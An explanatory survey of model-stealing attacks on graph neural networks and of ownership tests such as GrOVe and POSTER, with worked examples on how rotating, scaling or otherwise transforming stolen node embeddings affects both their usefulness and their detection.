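# Robustness of Ownership Verification for Graph Neural Networks to Transformations of Node Embeddings

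## What does it mean to show that a graph model was stolen?

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model for data structured as a network, such as papers that cite one another or customers who buy the same products. It turns each node into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which other models use to classify nodes, group them or predict links between them. Ownership verification is the attempt to determine whether one such model is a copy of another. Anyone who can query a model can train an imitation from its outputs. Verification becomes harder when the imitator rotates, rescales or otherwise transforms the imitation's embeddings so that they no longer resemble the original's.

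### From graph to embedding

A graph consists of nodes, edges between some pairs of nodes, and a vector of features for each node. In a citation network, the nodes are papers, an edge joins two papers when one cites the other, and the features record which words a paper contains. A graph neural network processes the graph by message passing. In each layer, it combines every node's current vector with those of its neighbours and applies a small learned function to the result.

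Suppose a graph has three nodes with edges A–B and A–C, and features A = (1, 0), B = (3, 2) and C = (2, 4). One common version of GraphSAGE, a widely used architecture, averages each node's features with those of its neighbours. That gives (2, 2) for A, (2, 1) for B and (1.5, 2) for C. A weight matrix learned in training then mixes the coordinates. If the matrix sends (x, y) to (x − y, 0.5x + y) and a last step replaces negative numbers with zero, the resulting embeddings are (0, 3) for A, (1, 2) for B and (0, 2.75) for C. B and C share no edge, but a second layer would carry C's features to B through A. Real embeddings are longer, commonly 64 to 256 coordinates.

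The network applies the same matrix to every node, so once trained, it can embed nodes and whole graphs it wasn't trained on. Such models are called inductive, while a transductive model works only on the single graph it was trained on. Two training runs that start from different random weights generally produce different matrices, and therefore different embeddings, even if the resulting models classify equally well.

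Firms have good reason to offer embeddings as well as predictions, because a customer can use one set of vectors for many purposes. Kumo, a graph-learning company, gives the example of a business that trains a model to predict which customers will leave, and later clusters the same customers by their embeddings. Amazon's graph database also supplies node embeddings along with predictions, according to AWS's *Artifacts produced by model training in Neptune ML*. With inductive models, such as the hosted GraphSAGE described in Neo4j's *Train once, embed forever*, new customers can enter the graph without retraining. Nandakumar and Chakrabarti (2026), in *COPYCOP*, borrow the term "embeddings as a service" from work on language models to describe the general arrangement in which users submit graphs and get node embeddings back. The commercial examples fit this description imperfectly, since in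 each of them the customer trains a model on their own graph instead of querying someone else's finished model.

### How a thief copies the model

*Model Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks* (Shen, He and colleagues, 2021) describes the attack usually taken as the starting point for this kind of theft. The attacker has a query graph drawn from the same distribution as the victim model's training data, and can send queries to the model through an interface and receive its responses. The attacker doesn't know the model's weights or architecture and can't interfere with its training.

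The thief submits each query node together with its surrounding subgraph and records the embedding h that comes back. Then the thief trains another graph network, of whatever architecture, so that its own output ĥ for the same node lands as close to h as possible. The quantity to minimise is the average distance over the n query nodes:

L = (1/n) Σ ‖ĥ − h‖

If the victim places node A at (0, 3) and the copy places it at (0.3, 2.6), A contributes a distance of 0.5. After this training, the thief freezes the network and trains a small classifier on top of it, using true labels for the query nodes. Shen and colleagues assume the thief has these labels. The network and the classifier together make up the surrogate. The training pushes the network to match the victim's own coordinates, although any equally informative coordinates would serve the thief. A new surrogate therefore uses the victim's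 coordinate system until somebody changes it.

Shen and colleagues call the attack Type I when the thief knows the edges of the query graph. In a Type II attack the thief has only the node features, for example after scraping user profiles from a social network that hides who knows whom, and has to estimate the edges before querying. The thief first links each node to its nearest neighbours in feature space, then refines the resulting graph by trading classification error against smoothness, connectivity and sparsity. On the Citeseer citation graph, when the target model returned embeddings, surrogates reached an accuracy of 0.879 with this refinement, 0.737 with nearest neighbours alone and 0.411 with random edges.

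Accuracy here is the share of nodes the surrogate labels correctly. Fidelity is the share it labels the same way as the victim, right or wrong. In *GROVE*, Waheed, Duddu and Asokan (2024) reran both attacks to evaluate GrOVe, their test that compares embeddings. For each of six datasets, they trained victims on 40% of the data and surrogates on a separate 40%, and averaged the results over several architectures. They also trained independent models, which had no contact with the victim, on the same portion as the victim.

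| Dataset | Victim accuracy | Independent accuracy | Type I accuracy | Type I fidelity | Type II accuracy | Type II fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM | 0.906 | 0.919 | 0.888 | 0.931 | 0.896 | 0.954 |
| Amazon | 0.879 | 0.876 | 0.861 | 0.870 | 0.842 | 0.848 |
| CiteSeer | 0.804 | 0.809 | 0.757 | 0.907 | 0.796 | 0.902 |
| CoAuthor | 0.926 | 0.928 | 0.919 | 0.949 | 0.919 | 0.948 |
| DBLP | 0.696 | 0.693 | 0.674 | 0.833 | 0.680 | 0.851 |
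| PubMed | 0.846 | 0.846 | 0.829 | 0.923 | 0.832 | 0.937 |

The surrogates are 0.7 to 4.7 percentage points less accurate than the victim, and a thief who doesn't know the edges does almost as well as one who does. The DBLP row gives the strongest hint of copying. There, the Type I surrogate is right on 67.4% of nodes but agrees with the victim on 83.3%, so the two make the same mistake on at least roughly 16% of nodes. But Waheed and colleagues report only accuracy for the independent models, not how often they agree with the victim (fidelity), so we can't tell how many mistakes an independently trained model would share with it.

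Later attacks need less data or less access to the victim model. *Efficient Model-Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks* (2024) improved on many of Shen and colleagues' results, though the older attack still did better in a number of comparisons where the victim returned predictions or two-dimensional projections. StealGNN, one of the attacks reviewed in *Defending against Model Extraction for GNNs with Model Reprogramming* (2026), needs no real graphs because a generative model produces its queries. *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (Podhajski, Dubiński and colleagues, 2025) reached 91% accuracy on a co-authorship graph with 100 queries and only predicted labels, where the best earlier attack needed about 5,000 queries and the embeddings as well. In this attack, the thief obtains the embedding network without querying the victim. For inductive models, the thief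 leaves the network at its random initial weights, which works surprisingly well; for transductive models, the thief trains it on their own unlabelled data. The thief then clusters the resulting embeddings, queries one node from each cluster, and fits a classifier to the returned labels.

In *Dagger*, Song, Jia and Palanisamy (2026) restrict the thief further. It receives only labels, for 5% of the nodes in the training graph, and knows only the edges among those nodes. They still report up to 18% higher fidelity than the strongest earlier attack, with about a twelfth of its queries. In the broadest comparison so far, *GraphIP-Bench*, Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran twelve attacks on ten graphs. At medium query budgets, the strongest attack exceeded 90% fidelity on most of the graphs. Fidelity was lower, at 77%, on a graph whose neighbouring nodes tend to belong to different classes.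 The victims in that benchmark return labels or class scores, so its figures show how easily a thief can copy predictions, but not how closely the copy's embeddings resemble the victim's.

### What counts as a copy

A surrogate is a model that someone obtained from the victim by extraction, with or without later changes, and an independent model is one whose maker never used the victim. Nandakumar and Chakrabarti formally define a model with embeddings h′ as a surrogate of a victim with embeddings h if there are functions ĥ and φ such that ĥ stays within a small distance ε of h on every realistic graph, and h′ = φ(ĥ). Here ĥ can be read as an imitation of h, and φ as a change that disguises it. How much the definition covers depends on which functions φ are allowed.

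In the attack described by Podhajski and colleagues, the thief takes the victim's labels but builds the embedding network without the victim, so there is no reason to expect its embeddings to be a disguised version of the victim's. The model is still stolen in the ordinary sense, but its embeddings contain no evidence of the theft for a test to detect, even if the test handles rotations and similar transformations well.

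A model that a rival trains from scratch on the owner's training data counts as independent here, even if it has the same architecture. The owner's complaint is that someone took the model, which is the product of tuning and computation, and a rival who has repeated that work has not taken it. An owner whose data were secret may also object to the use of the data, which is what tests of dataset ownership are for. For example, dataset inference, a method for image models, checks whether the owner's training examples lie unusually far from a suspect model's decision boundary, and such a test would flag the rival's model too.

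Waheed and colleagues tested which of these claims embeddings can support. They trained 54 pairs of models, each pair on the same data, then embedded a common set of nodes with each model and plotted the embeddings in two dimensions. In every pair, the two models' points were distinguishable. They then compared 108 combinations of victim, surrogate and independent model, and found that the surrogate's points resembled the victim's while the independent model's stood apart. Judging plots by eye is weak evidence, since reducing embeddings to two dimensions distorts distances. But the test was demanding, because the independent models shared the victim's training set, which is where a false accusation is most likely. Embeddings therefore seem usable as evidence of whether one model was copied from another, but not of whether two models share training data.

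The evidence may be a watermark or a fingerprint. A watermark is a signal that the owner trains into the victim, for example an odd label that it returns only for graphs containing a secret pattern. An innocent model should rarely show this signal by chance. But the owner has to plan ahead and alter the training, which may reduce accuracy, and extraction may lose the signal anyway. As Nandakumar and Chakrabarti point out, a thief who queries the victim with ordinary graphs never includes the secret pattern, so the copy may not learn the odd label. On a graph of computer products, Zhao and colleagues could verify each of four watermarks on the victim 100% of the time, but on the extracted surrogates the rates fell to 59.2%, 14.7%, 10.0% and 0%.

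A fingerprint is a property that the victim model already has, so it works for models already on the market. But the owner must show that innocent models lack the property, which requires independent models for comparison.

The information available to either kind of test depends on what the models return. The type of response matters fairly little to the thief. With GraphSAGE as both victim and surrogate on PubMed, Shen and colleagues obtained a fidelity of 0.941 from embeddings, 0.924 from class probabilities and 0.888 from a two-dimensional projection. It matters much more to the verifier, because a predicted label on PubMed is one of three classes, while an embedding may hold 256 numbers. Waheed and colleagues can still apply GrOVe if the victim returns only labels, but they then need access to the victim's internals.

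Researchers disagree about how often services return embeddings. Shen and colleagues say that services commonly return them to customers who visualise graphs or adapt a trained model to new tasks. Song and colleagues object that providers often return only labels for security reasons, and Podhajski and colleagues also treat labels as the most common output. If the objection is right, tests on embeddings apply to only part of the market, unless owners have to register their models with a verifier who can inspect them in a dispute.

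### Counting the mistakes

An ownership test produces a false positive when it flags an independent model as stolen, and a false negative when it misses a surrogate, which is a copy of the owner's model. The false positive rate is the share of independent models that the test flags, and the false negative rate is the share of surrogates that it misses. Suppose a test gives each suspect model a score and flags those above a threshold. Four surrogates score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five independent models score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, the test misses one surrogate and flags one independent model, so the false negative rate is 25% and the false positive rate is 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 would reduce the false positive rate to zero but increase the false negative rate to 50%.

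AUC (area under the curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen surrogate scores higher than a randomly chosen independent model. The example contains 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs. The surrogates at 0.9 and 0.8 each score higher than all five independent models, the one at 0.6 scores higher than four, and the one at 0.3 scores higher than three, so the AUC is 17/20 = 0.85. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

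Nandakumar and Chakrabarti report AUC, pooling surrogates and independent models across random seeds and five architectures, while Waheed and colleagues report error rates at a fixed threshold, and neither measure can be converted into the other. A perfect AUC also doesn't guarantee correct verdicts. If every surrogate scored 0.31 and every independent model 0.29, the AUC would be perfect, but a threshold of 0.5 would classify every surrogate as independent. Small error rates can also mislead when copies are rare. If ten of 1,000 suspect models are copies, a false positive rate of 2% means that about twenty independent models are wrongly flagged, twice the number of actual copies.

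## Which changes to embeddings leave them useful?

A thief who wants customers has to disguise the copied embeddings with a function φ that leaves them useful. Replacing every vector with zeros, for example, would hide the theft completely but make the embeddings useless. Nandakumar and Chakrabarti tried twenty functions on graph embeddings, including every kind discussed below except added noise and projection to fewer dimensions.

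### What each transformation preserves

Suppose a model places node A at (3, 4), node B at (4, 3) and node C at (6, 8). A and B both have length 5 and are about 16 degrees apart as seen from the origin. C lies in the same direction as A, twice as far out. The distance from A to B is √2, or about 1.41, and the distance from A to C is 5, about 3.5 times as far.

A rotation by 90 degrees sends (x, y) to (−y, x), so A moves to (−4, 3), 7.07 units away, and B moves to (−3, 4). Both still have length 5, and they are still 1.41 units and 16 degrees apart. Scaling by 5 instead gives A = (15, 20) and B = (20, 15). Lengths and distances grow fivefold, while the angle and the ratio of distances stay the same. Cubing each coordinate gives A = (27, 64), B = (64, 27) and C = (216, 512). The angle between A and B grows to 44 degrees, and C is now 9.3 times as far from A as B is.

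Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, describe six groups of transformations that researchers often treat as making no real difference to a representation: permutations, orthogonal transformations (called "rotations" here, although they include reflections), uniform scalings, translations, invertible matrices, and affine maps, which combine an invertible matrix with a translation. Every permutation is a rotation, and every rotation is an invertible matrix. The table adds changes outside these groups. Its angles are those between two embeddings as seen from the origin.

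| Transformation | Formula | Lengths | Distances | Angles | Distance ratios | Can the original be recovered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | h′ = Ph, P reorders coordinates | same | same | same | same | yes |
| Rotation | h′ = Qh, QᵀQ = I | same | same | same | same | yes |
| Uniform scaling | h′ = ch, c > 0 | times c | times c | same | same | yes |
| Translation | h′ = h + d | change | same | change | same | yes |
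| Separate scaling | h′ⱼ = cⱼhⱼ, no cⱼ zero | change | change | change | change | yes |
| General invertible matrix | h′ = Mh | change | change | change | change | yes |
| Up-projection by adding zeros | h′ = (h, 0, …, 0) | same | same | same | same | yes |
| Up-projection by a tall matrix | h′ = Uh, U of full rank | change | change | change | change | yes |
| arctan, exp, sinh, cube, fifth power | h′ⱼ = f(hⱼ) | change | change | change | change | yes, barring overflow and rounding |
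| Sigmoid, tanh | h′ⱼ = f(hⱼ) | change | change | change | change | only while values stay moderate |
| Normalisation to unit length | h′ = h/‖h‖ | all become 1 | change | same | change | no |
| Projection to fewer dimensions | h′ = Vh, V has fewer rows than columns | change | change | change | change | no |
| Added noise | h′ = h + η, η random | change | change | change | change | approximately at best |

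Translation can greatly change the angle between two embeddings, though it preserves the distance between them. Subtracting (3, 3) from every embedding puts A at (0, 1) and B at (1, 0). The two embeddings pointed in nearly the same direction before and are now at right angles, but they are still 1.41 apart.

Scaling coordinates by different factors can change which nodes are neighbours. C is originally closer to A (5 units) than to B (5.4 units). Doubling every first coordinate puts C 7.2 units from A and 6.4 from B, so its nearest neighbour is now B. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) reports that, in general, translation, rotation and uniform scaling preserve the order of distances, but uneven scaling can reverse it.

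A thief who can rotate embeddings and scale each coordinate separately can apply any invertible matrix, because every such matrix is the product of a rotation, a separate scaling of each coordinate and another rotation. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al., 2019) proves that a similarity score which no invertible matrix can change is useless when embeddings have at least as many coordinates as there are nodes to compare. If each model's node vectors are linearly independent, some invertible matrix turns one model's vectors into the other's, so every pair of models gets the same score. A verifier who wants to use such a score on 256-coordinate embeddings therefore needs more than 256 nodes.

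### Why a refitted model loses little

Most customers feed embeddings into a further model of their own, which they train on labelled examples. Suppose this model is a linear classifier with scores Wh + b, and the thief replaces h with h′ = Mh + d, where M is invertible. The classifier with weights W′ = WM⁻¹ and intercept b′ = b − WM⁻¹d then gives

W′h′ + b′ = WM⁻¹(Mh + d) + b − WM⁻¹d = Wh + b.

Every score is unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues make the same argument for layers inside a network, where the next layer's weights can cancel any invertible matrix.

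In the example, if the rule is x − y, with negative scores for A's class and positive scores for B's, then A scores −1 and B scores 1. The 90-degree rotation moves A to (−4, 3) and B to (−3, 4). Changing the weights from (1, −1) to (1, 1) gives both points the same scores as before. The customer doesn't need to know about the rotation, because training on the rotated embeddings can find these weights directly. Up-projection works the same way, with a left inverse of the tall matrix U in place of M⁻¹.

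The algebra shows that an equally good classifier exists, but not that training will find it. Kornblith and colleagues point out that gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which its inputs vary most. If training stops early, or the model has more parameters than the data can determine, the result depends on the scale of the inputs. Rotating the inputs doesn't change the distribution of training outcomes for networks whose initial weights favour no direction, but a matrix that stretches some directions more than others may change it. Even uniform scaling matters if the customer penalises large weights. Scaling the embeddings by 5 lets the weights shrink fivefold, which reduces a squared penalty by a factor of 25. Customers can avoid much of this trouble by standardising each coordinate before training.

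No matrix can undo an elementwise nonlinearity, such as cubing each coordinate. Suppose two nodes of one class are at (4, 4) and (5, 5), and two of another are at (6, 0) and (0, 6). The line x + y = 7 separates the classes. Cubing moves the first pair to (64, 64) and (125, 125) and the second to (216, 0) and (0, 216). The segment joining the first pair now crosses the segment joining the second at (108, 108), so no linear classifier can separate the classes, however well the customer trains it. A small neural network can still separate them by learning a curved boundary.

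By contrast, a decision tree that splits on one coordinate at a time is harmed more by rotation than by cubing. Cubing only changes the threshold of a split, for example from 3.5 to 42.875, and the same nodes stay on either side. Rotation mixes the coordinates, so the tree may need many splits to approximate what was a single split. How much a transformation reduces the embeddings' usefulness therefore depends partly on which model the customer chooses.

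### Customers who don't refit

Some customers want to keep using a classifier they already have. Its weights (1, −1) give both A and B a score of −7 on the rotated embeddings, which puts B in the wrong class.

Such rotations also arise without any theft. *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs* (Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec, 2017), which introduced GraphSAGE, discusses older methods such as DeepWalk and node2vec that learn embeddings from random walks on a graph. Rotating the embeddings doesn't change the value of these methods' training objective, so two training runs may produce embeddings that are rotated relative to each other. A classifier trained on one graph's embeddings then gives essentially random output on another's. Predicting links from dot products still works because rotation preserves dot products, as with A and B, whose dot product is 24 both before and after the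 rotation.

Gürsoy, Haddad and Bothorel (2021), in *Alignment and stability of embeddings*, measured the damage on seven networks that change over time, from school friendships to messages among 46,049 Yahoo users. They embedded the networks with 13 methods, trained node classifiers on the embeddings from one point in time and tested them on those from the next. Undoing the shift and rotation between the two sets raised accuracy by up to 90% for methods that embed each point in time separately, and by up to 40% for methods designed for changing networks. The classifiers stayed fixed, so these gains don't measure what a customer would lose after refitting. But if a thief's service used a new rotation every week, its customers' models would stop working every week, so the thief has to apply the same φ to all nodes and keep it.

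Other customers use the embeddings without a trained model, to look up the most similar nodes or cluster nodes by distance. Rotation and uniform scaling leave these results unchanged, but cubing, uneven scaling and most invertible matrices can alter them, with no classifier to compensate. Translation preserves Euclidean distances but can change dot products. For example, subtracting (3, 3) from A and B reduces their dot product from 24 to 0. Rotation can also make embeddings less useful when individual coordinates have a meaning, as in the word embeddings that Klabunde and colleagues mention, where one axis runs from "bright" to "dark".

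In *Geometric Instability of Graph Neural Networks on Large Graphs*, Morris, Shen and colleagues (2023) propose that a measure of how much graph embeddings vary between training runs should ignore rotation and translation, and count only changes that the final layer or a downstream model cannot compensate for. This is reasonable if the downstream model is refitted or the embeddings are used only for their distances. But translation changes raw dot products, so a measure for link prediction based on them should count translation unless the customer centres the embeddings first.

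### Where information disappears

Normalisation divides each embedding by its length, so A and C both become (0.6, 0.8). If the two nodes belong to different classes, no downstream model, however complex, can then tell them apart. How much usefulness is lost depends on what information the lengths carried. Hamilton and colleagues note that most of the random-walk methods already normalise their embeddings. Normalising those embeddings again changes nothing.

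Sigmoid and tanh lose no information in exact arithmetic, but both level off at large values. With tanh, A becomes (0.9951, 0.9993) and B becomes (0.9993, 0.9951), which reduces their distance from 1.41 to 0.006. A customer can still stretch the values back out. But if the thief first scales by 5, all four coordinates are 15 or 20, and in the 32-bit arithmetic common in neural networks the tanh of either number rounds to exactly 1, so A and B become the same point. Arctan levels off much more slowly, so arctan 15 (1.504) and arctan 20 (1.521) are still easy to distinguish. Exp and sinh grow so quickly that they exceed the largest 32-bit number at inputs of about 89.

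Projection to fewer dimensions merges points that differ only in the discarded directions. Nandakumar and Chakrabarti assume that a thief will avoid it because it loses information. This assumption is sound if customers have many uses for the embeddings, but weaker if the thief knows the task. A linear classifier for k classes depends only on differences between class scores, so it uses at most k − 1 directions of the embedding. In the two-class example, the single number x − y is enough. A thief who sells embeddings for one known three-class problem could in principle reduce them to two coordinates without making that classifier less accurate, though the embeddings would then be nearly useless for anything else.

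Shen and colleagues trained surrogates on two-dimensional projections of embeddings made with t-SNE, a method designed for plotting. Their results give some idea of how much accuracy such a reduction loses on graphs. When the victim and surrogate both used GraphSAGE, accuracy was lower than with full embeddings by 0.4 percentage points on ACM and 3.7 on PubMed, which have three classes each. The loss was about 12 points on DBLP (four classes) and Coauthor (five), 18.3 on Citeseer (six) and 19.2 on Amazon (eight). This pattern fits the argument about directions, although the six graphs differ in other ways. The surrogates also had to learn to reproduce t-SNE's distortions, so a well-chosen linear projection might reduce accuracy less.

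Noise is the only change in the table that isn't a function of the embedding. If the thief draws fresh noise for each query, a customer can query the same node n times and average the answers, which reduces the noise by a factor of √n. If each node always gets the same noise, asking again doesn't help. Shen and colleagues tested noise as a defence by adding it to the embeddings that a victim model returned on the ACM graph. The accuracy of surrogates trained on those embeddings hardly changed as the noise grew. But training averages over many noisy answers, and the finished surrogate adds no noise. If a thief adds noise to a surrogate's output, it affects every customer's predictions, and the experiment doesn't measure how much less useful the embeddings become.

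### The measured cost of a disguise

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured how much usefulness embeddings lose when rotation, scaling and shifting are combined to disguise them. Their paper, *Rotation, Scale, and Translation Resilient Black-box Fingerprinting for Intellectual Property Protection*, introduces POSTER, a detector that aligns two sets of embeddings before comparing them. They rotated embeddings by a random angle of up to 180 degrees either way, scaled them by a factor between 0.1 and 10, and shifted each coordinate by up to 10. Every embedding in a run received the same treatment, and the results are averages over ten runs.

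The image task was to decide whether two photographs show the same face, using 128-coordinate embeddings from two networks. The text experiments used 1,536-coordinate embeddings from an OpenAI model, with a prediction network trained on them for each of four datasets. The last column gives the accuracy of extracted surrogates without any disguise.

| Task | Embedding model | Original | Transformed | Loss (points) | Surrogate, untransformed |
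|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face verification | MobileNet | 98.23% | 98.12% | 0.11 | 96.35% |
| Face verification | Inception-ResNet | 98.78% | 98.70% | 0.08 | 98.33% |
| Enron spam | OpenAI text model | 96.32% | 94.80% | 1.52 | 94.10% |
| SST2 film reviews | OpenAI text model | 95.78% | 94.86% | 0.92 | 91.12% |
| MIND news | OpenAI text model | 79.16% | 76.32% | 2.84 | 75.31% |
| AG News | OpenAI text model | 95.20% | 94.26% | 0.94 | 93.30% |

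In all six cases, disguising the embeddings reduced accuracy less than extracting the model did. A thief who accepts the loss from extraction has little reason to reject the further loss from rotating, scaling and shifting the embeddings, though Zhang and colleagues measured the two losses separately, not combined. The losses on text aren't negligible. On Enron, the error rate rose from 3.68% to 5.20%, an increase of about two fifths.

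Rotation, scaling and translation are all reversible, so these losses can't come from missing information. Training is the more likely cause. The original embeddings have length 1, so a shift can move them by several times their own length, and the prediction network must then detect small differences on top of a large constant. If so, a customer who centred and rescaled the embeddings before training would avoid most of the loss. The experiment doesn't test this or separate the effects of the three transformations.

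No one appears to have made the equivalent measurement for graph embeddings. Nandakumar and Chakrabarti argue that a thief can transform embeddings and keep similar downstream accuracy, but for their twenty transformations they report only how the detectors' verdicts change. The missing measurement matters less for invertible matrices and translations, because the algebra of refitting is the same whether the vectors describe faces or nodes. It is not known how much downstream accuracy, if any, graph embeddings lose under the exponential, the fifth power and normalisation. If a detector fails when a surrogate's embeddings pass through one of these functions, the failure is a practical weakness only if customers would still want the transformed embeddings.

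## Why does comparing coordinates fail, and does aligning the embeddings first repair it?

Rotating the embeddings barely affects a customer who refits, but it defeats a test that compares embeddings coordinate by coordinate. GrOVe, which Waheed and colleagues presented as the first fingerprinting method for graph neural networks, is such a test. It works well as long as the thief leaves the surrogate in the victim's coordinate system.

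### How GrOVe reaches a verdict

Since a new surrogate imitates the victim's coordinates, Waheed and colleagues tried averaging the distance between the victim's and suspect's embeddings over many nodes and flagging the suspect if the average fell below a threshold. The distances from victims to surrogates and from victims to independent models had different distributions, but these overlapped so much that error rates were high.

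One reason why a plain distance can mislead is that it gives every coordinate equal weight. Suppose a surrogate's squared differences from the victim are 0.1 in the first coordinate and 9 in the second, while an independent model's are 4 and 4. The totals are 9.1 and 8, so the independent model looks closer. If surrogates usually get the first coordinate right and the second wrong, a test that relies on the first would separate the models. GrOVe therefore keeps the differences separate and trains a classifier on them:

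1. The verifier trains several surrogates of the victim and several independent models, and embeds the nodes of a verification graph with all of them.
2. For each node, the verifier subtracts each model's embedding from the victim's and squares the result in every coordinate. Embeddings with 256 coordinates give a list of 256 squared differences per node.
3. The verifier trains a small neural network to distinguish the surrogates' lists from the independent models' lists.
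4. For a suspect model, the verifier computes the same lists and runs the classifier on each. If it labels more than half of the nodes "similar", the verdict is that the suspect is a surrogate.

The 50% threshold hardly matters in practice because the classifier labels about 90% of nodes as similar for a surrogate and about 10% for an independent model.

Waheed and colleagues evaluated GrOVe on six datasets, with victims of three architectures: GraphSAGE, GAT (which learns how much weight to give each neighbour) and GIN (which sums the neighbours' vectors and passes the total through a small network). They trained a separate classifier for each victim on three independent models and two surrogates, tested it on 45 newly trained models, and repeated the experiment five times. GrOVe identified every surrogate. It wrongly flagged 3.4% of independent models on Amazon, 2.2% on ACM and 0.2% on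 PubMed, and none on the other three datasets.

These are strong results, particularly since the independent models shared the victim's training data. The surrogates used to train the classifier all came from Type I attacks, in which the thief knows the graph's edges, but the classifier also identified every surrogate from Type II attacks. The verification nodes were the same in training and testing, so the experiment shows that the classifier generalises to new models but not that it generalises to new nodes. This is a minor weakness because the verifier chooses the nodes. Preparing the classifier took a moderate amount of time, up to three hours, or roughly eight to twelve times as long as training the victim. A more important limitation is that every surrogate came from one family of attacks, which pulls the copy towards the victim's own coordinates.

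### What a rotation does to the test

If the victim model places node A at (3, 4), a perfect stolen copy does too. Rotating the copy's embeddings by 90 degrees moves A to (−4, 3), so its squared differences from the victim's coordinates are 49 and 1. An independent model that places A at (2, 5) has squared differences of 1 and 1, so the stolen model looks far less similar to the victim than the independent one.

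Even a permutation is enough to make the comparison fail. If the thief swaps the two coordinates, A moves to (4, 3), and the squared differences are 1 and 1, the same as for the independent model. GrOVe's classifier may be more vulnerable to permutation than a plain distance, because it has learned which coordinates surrogates reproduce well.

Changing the dimension causes a more basic problem. If the thief appends a zero and returns (3, 4, 0), the verifier has nothing to subtract from the third coordinate, and the classifier doesn't accept a list of the wrong length. Nandakumar and Chakrabarti point out that GrOVe applies only when both models have the same embedding dimension. The verifier could pad the victim's embeddings with zeros, but that would help only if the thief hadn't also mixed the coordinates.

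Training the classifier on rotated surrogates can't make GrOVe robust to random rotations, although Waheed and colleagues did something similar for pruned copies and conjecture that the same approach could work against future evasion techniques. A random rotation is equally likely to send a node's embedding in any direction, so a single rotated embedding reveals only the original's length, and rescaling hides even that. The evidence of copying is that the same rotation relates the two models at every node, but GrOVe doesn't use this evidence because it classifies each node separately and then counts votes. Waheed and colleagues recognise the danger of post-processing and deal with it by letting the verifier inspect the suspect model, a procedural rule that leaves the test itself unchanged.

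### Finding the rotation

A verifier who considers all the nodes together can estimate the rotation and undo it. Let pᵢ be the suspect's embedding of node i and qᵢ the victim's. The task is to find the orthogonal matrix R that minimises

Σ ‖Rpᵢ − qᵢ‖².

This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem. Since R doesn't change lengths, expanding the square gives

Σ ‖pᵢ‖² + Σ ‖qᵢ‖² − 2 Σ qᵢᵀRpᵢ,

and only the last term depends on R. That term contains the sum Σ qᵢᵀRpᵢ, which equals the trace of RH, where H = Σ pᵢqᵢᵀ. So the best R is the one that makes this trace as large as possible.

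Singular value decomposition writes H as USVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and S is diagonal with non-negative entries σⱼ. The trace of RH is then the trace of ZS, where Z = VᵀRU, and this equals Σ zⱼⱼσⱼ. Because Z is orthogonal, none of its entries can exceed 1. The trace is therefore largest when Z is the identity matrix, which gives

R = VUᵀ.

In the running example, the victim has A at (3, 4) and B at (4, 3), and the rotated copy has them at (−4, 3) and (−3, 4). The matrix H has rows (−24, −25) and (25, 24), and its singular values are 49 and 1. The formula gives a rotation by −90 degrees, which moves both nodes exactly back to the victim's coordinates and reduces the total squared distance from 100 to 0. For an independent model with A at (2, 5) and B at (5, 1), the best rotation reduces the total only from 7 to about 6.7.

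Two nodes were the minimum here because a rotation can turn any single vector to point in any direction. With A alone, the verifier could rotate the independent model's (2, 5) to within 0.4 of (3, 4). The more nodes a single rotation has to fit, the less likely it is to fit an independent model by chance.

The same calculation handles a shift and a change of scale. The verifier removes a shift by subtracting each model's average embedding before computing H. The best scale factor is then Σσⱼ / Σ‖pᵢ‖². The solution also covers reflections, so it undoes any permutation. If the thief adds zeros and then rotates, the verifier can pad the victim's embeddings to the same dimension and proceed as before.

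Aligning the embeddings by rotation, shift and uniform scaling preserves the ratios between distances. It therefore can't undo a transformation that changes those ratios, such as cubing every coordinate or scaling the coordinates by different factors.

### POSTER's version of alignment

Zhang and colleagues turned alignment into an ownership test, POSTER, for models that embed images or text. They find the rotation with the Procrustes solution above but estimate the scale differently. They assume the victim's embeddings all have length 1, so they lie on a sphere of radius 1 around the origin. Rotation keeps the points on this sphere, scaling changes its radius, and a shift moves its centre. POSTER fits a sphere to the suspect's embeddings by least squares and divides the embeddings by its radius.

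For example, suppose the victim's embeddings are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The thief rotates them by 90 degrees, multiplies them by 5 and adds (2, 3), which gives (2, 8), (−3, 3) and (2, −2). The only circle through these three points has centre (2, 3) and radius 5, so the scale correction is 1/5.

After alignment, POSTER computes the mean squared distance s between the two sets of embeddings. To judge whether s is small, Zhang and colleagues collect M clean reference models and compute the corresponding distance between the aligned suspect and each of them. If these distances have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the test statistic is

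t = (μ − s) / (σ/√M).

A large positive t means the suspect is much closer to the victim than to the references. Zhang and colleagues use three reference models, 5,000 samples and a p-value threshold of 0.001. The table gives their results and the squared distances to the victim, both for undisguised surrogates and for surrogates disguised by a combination of random rotation, scaling and shifting.

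| Surrogate | t, no disguise | t, disguised | Distance, no disguise | Distance, disguised | Distance, disguised then aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet (faces) | 31.87 | 32.06 | 0.29 | 329.24 | 0.29 |
| Inception-ResNet (faces) | 39.11 | 39.22 | 0.26 | 25.65 | 0.25 |
| Enron (text) | 36.92 | 37.42 | 0.04 | 25.36 | 0.03 |
| SST2 (text) | 23.84 | 24.41 | 0.03 | 25.38 | 0.02 |
| MIND (text) | 178.62 | 192.83 | 0.02 | 25.26 | 0.02 |
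| AG News (text) | 51.09 | 51.72 | 0.03 | 25.18 | 0.02 |

The distances clearly show that alignment works. A transformation that multiplies the squared distance by about a hundred or more has no effect on it once POSTER has undone the transformation. The t-values also barely change when Zhang and colleagues apply rotation, scaling or shifting alone, whatever the angle, factor or length.

The test built on these distances is much less convincing. Every suspect model in the experiments was stolen, so they don't measure a false positive rate. The t-test has only two degrees of freedom because it uses three reference models, however many samples the verifier uses. With two degrees of freedom, the SST2 surrogate's t-value of 23.84 gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.0018. That is above the threshold, although Zhang and colleagues list it as 0.001.

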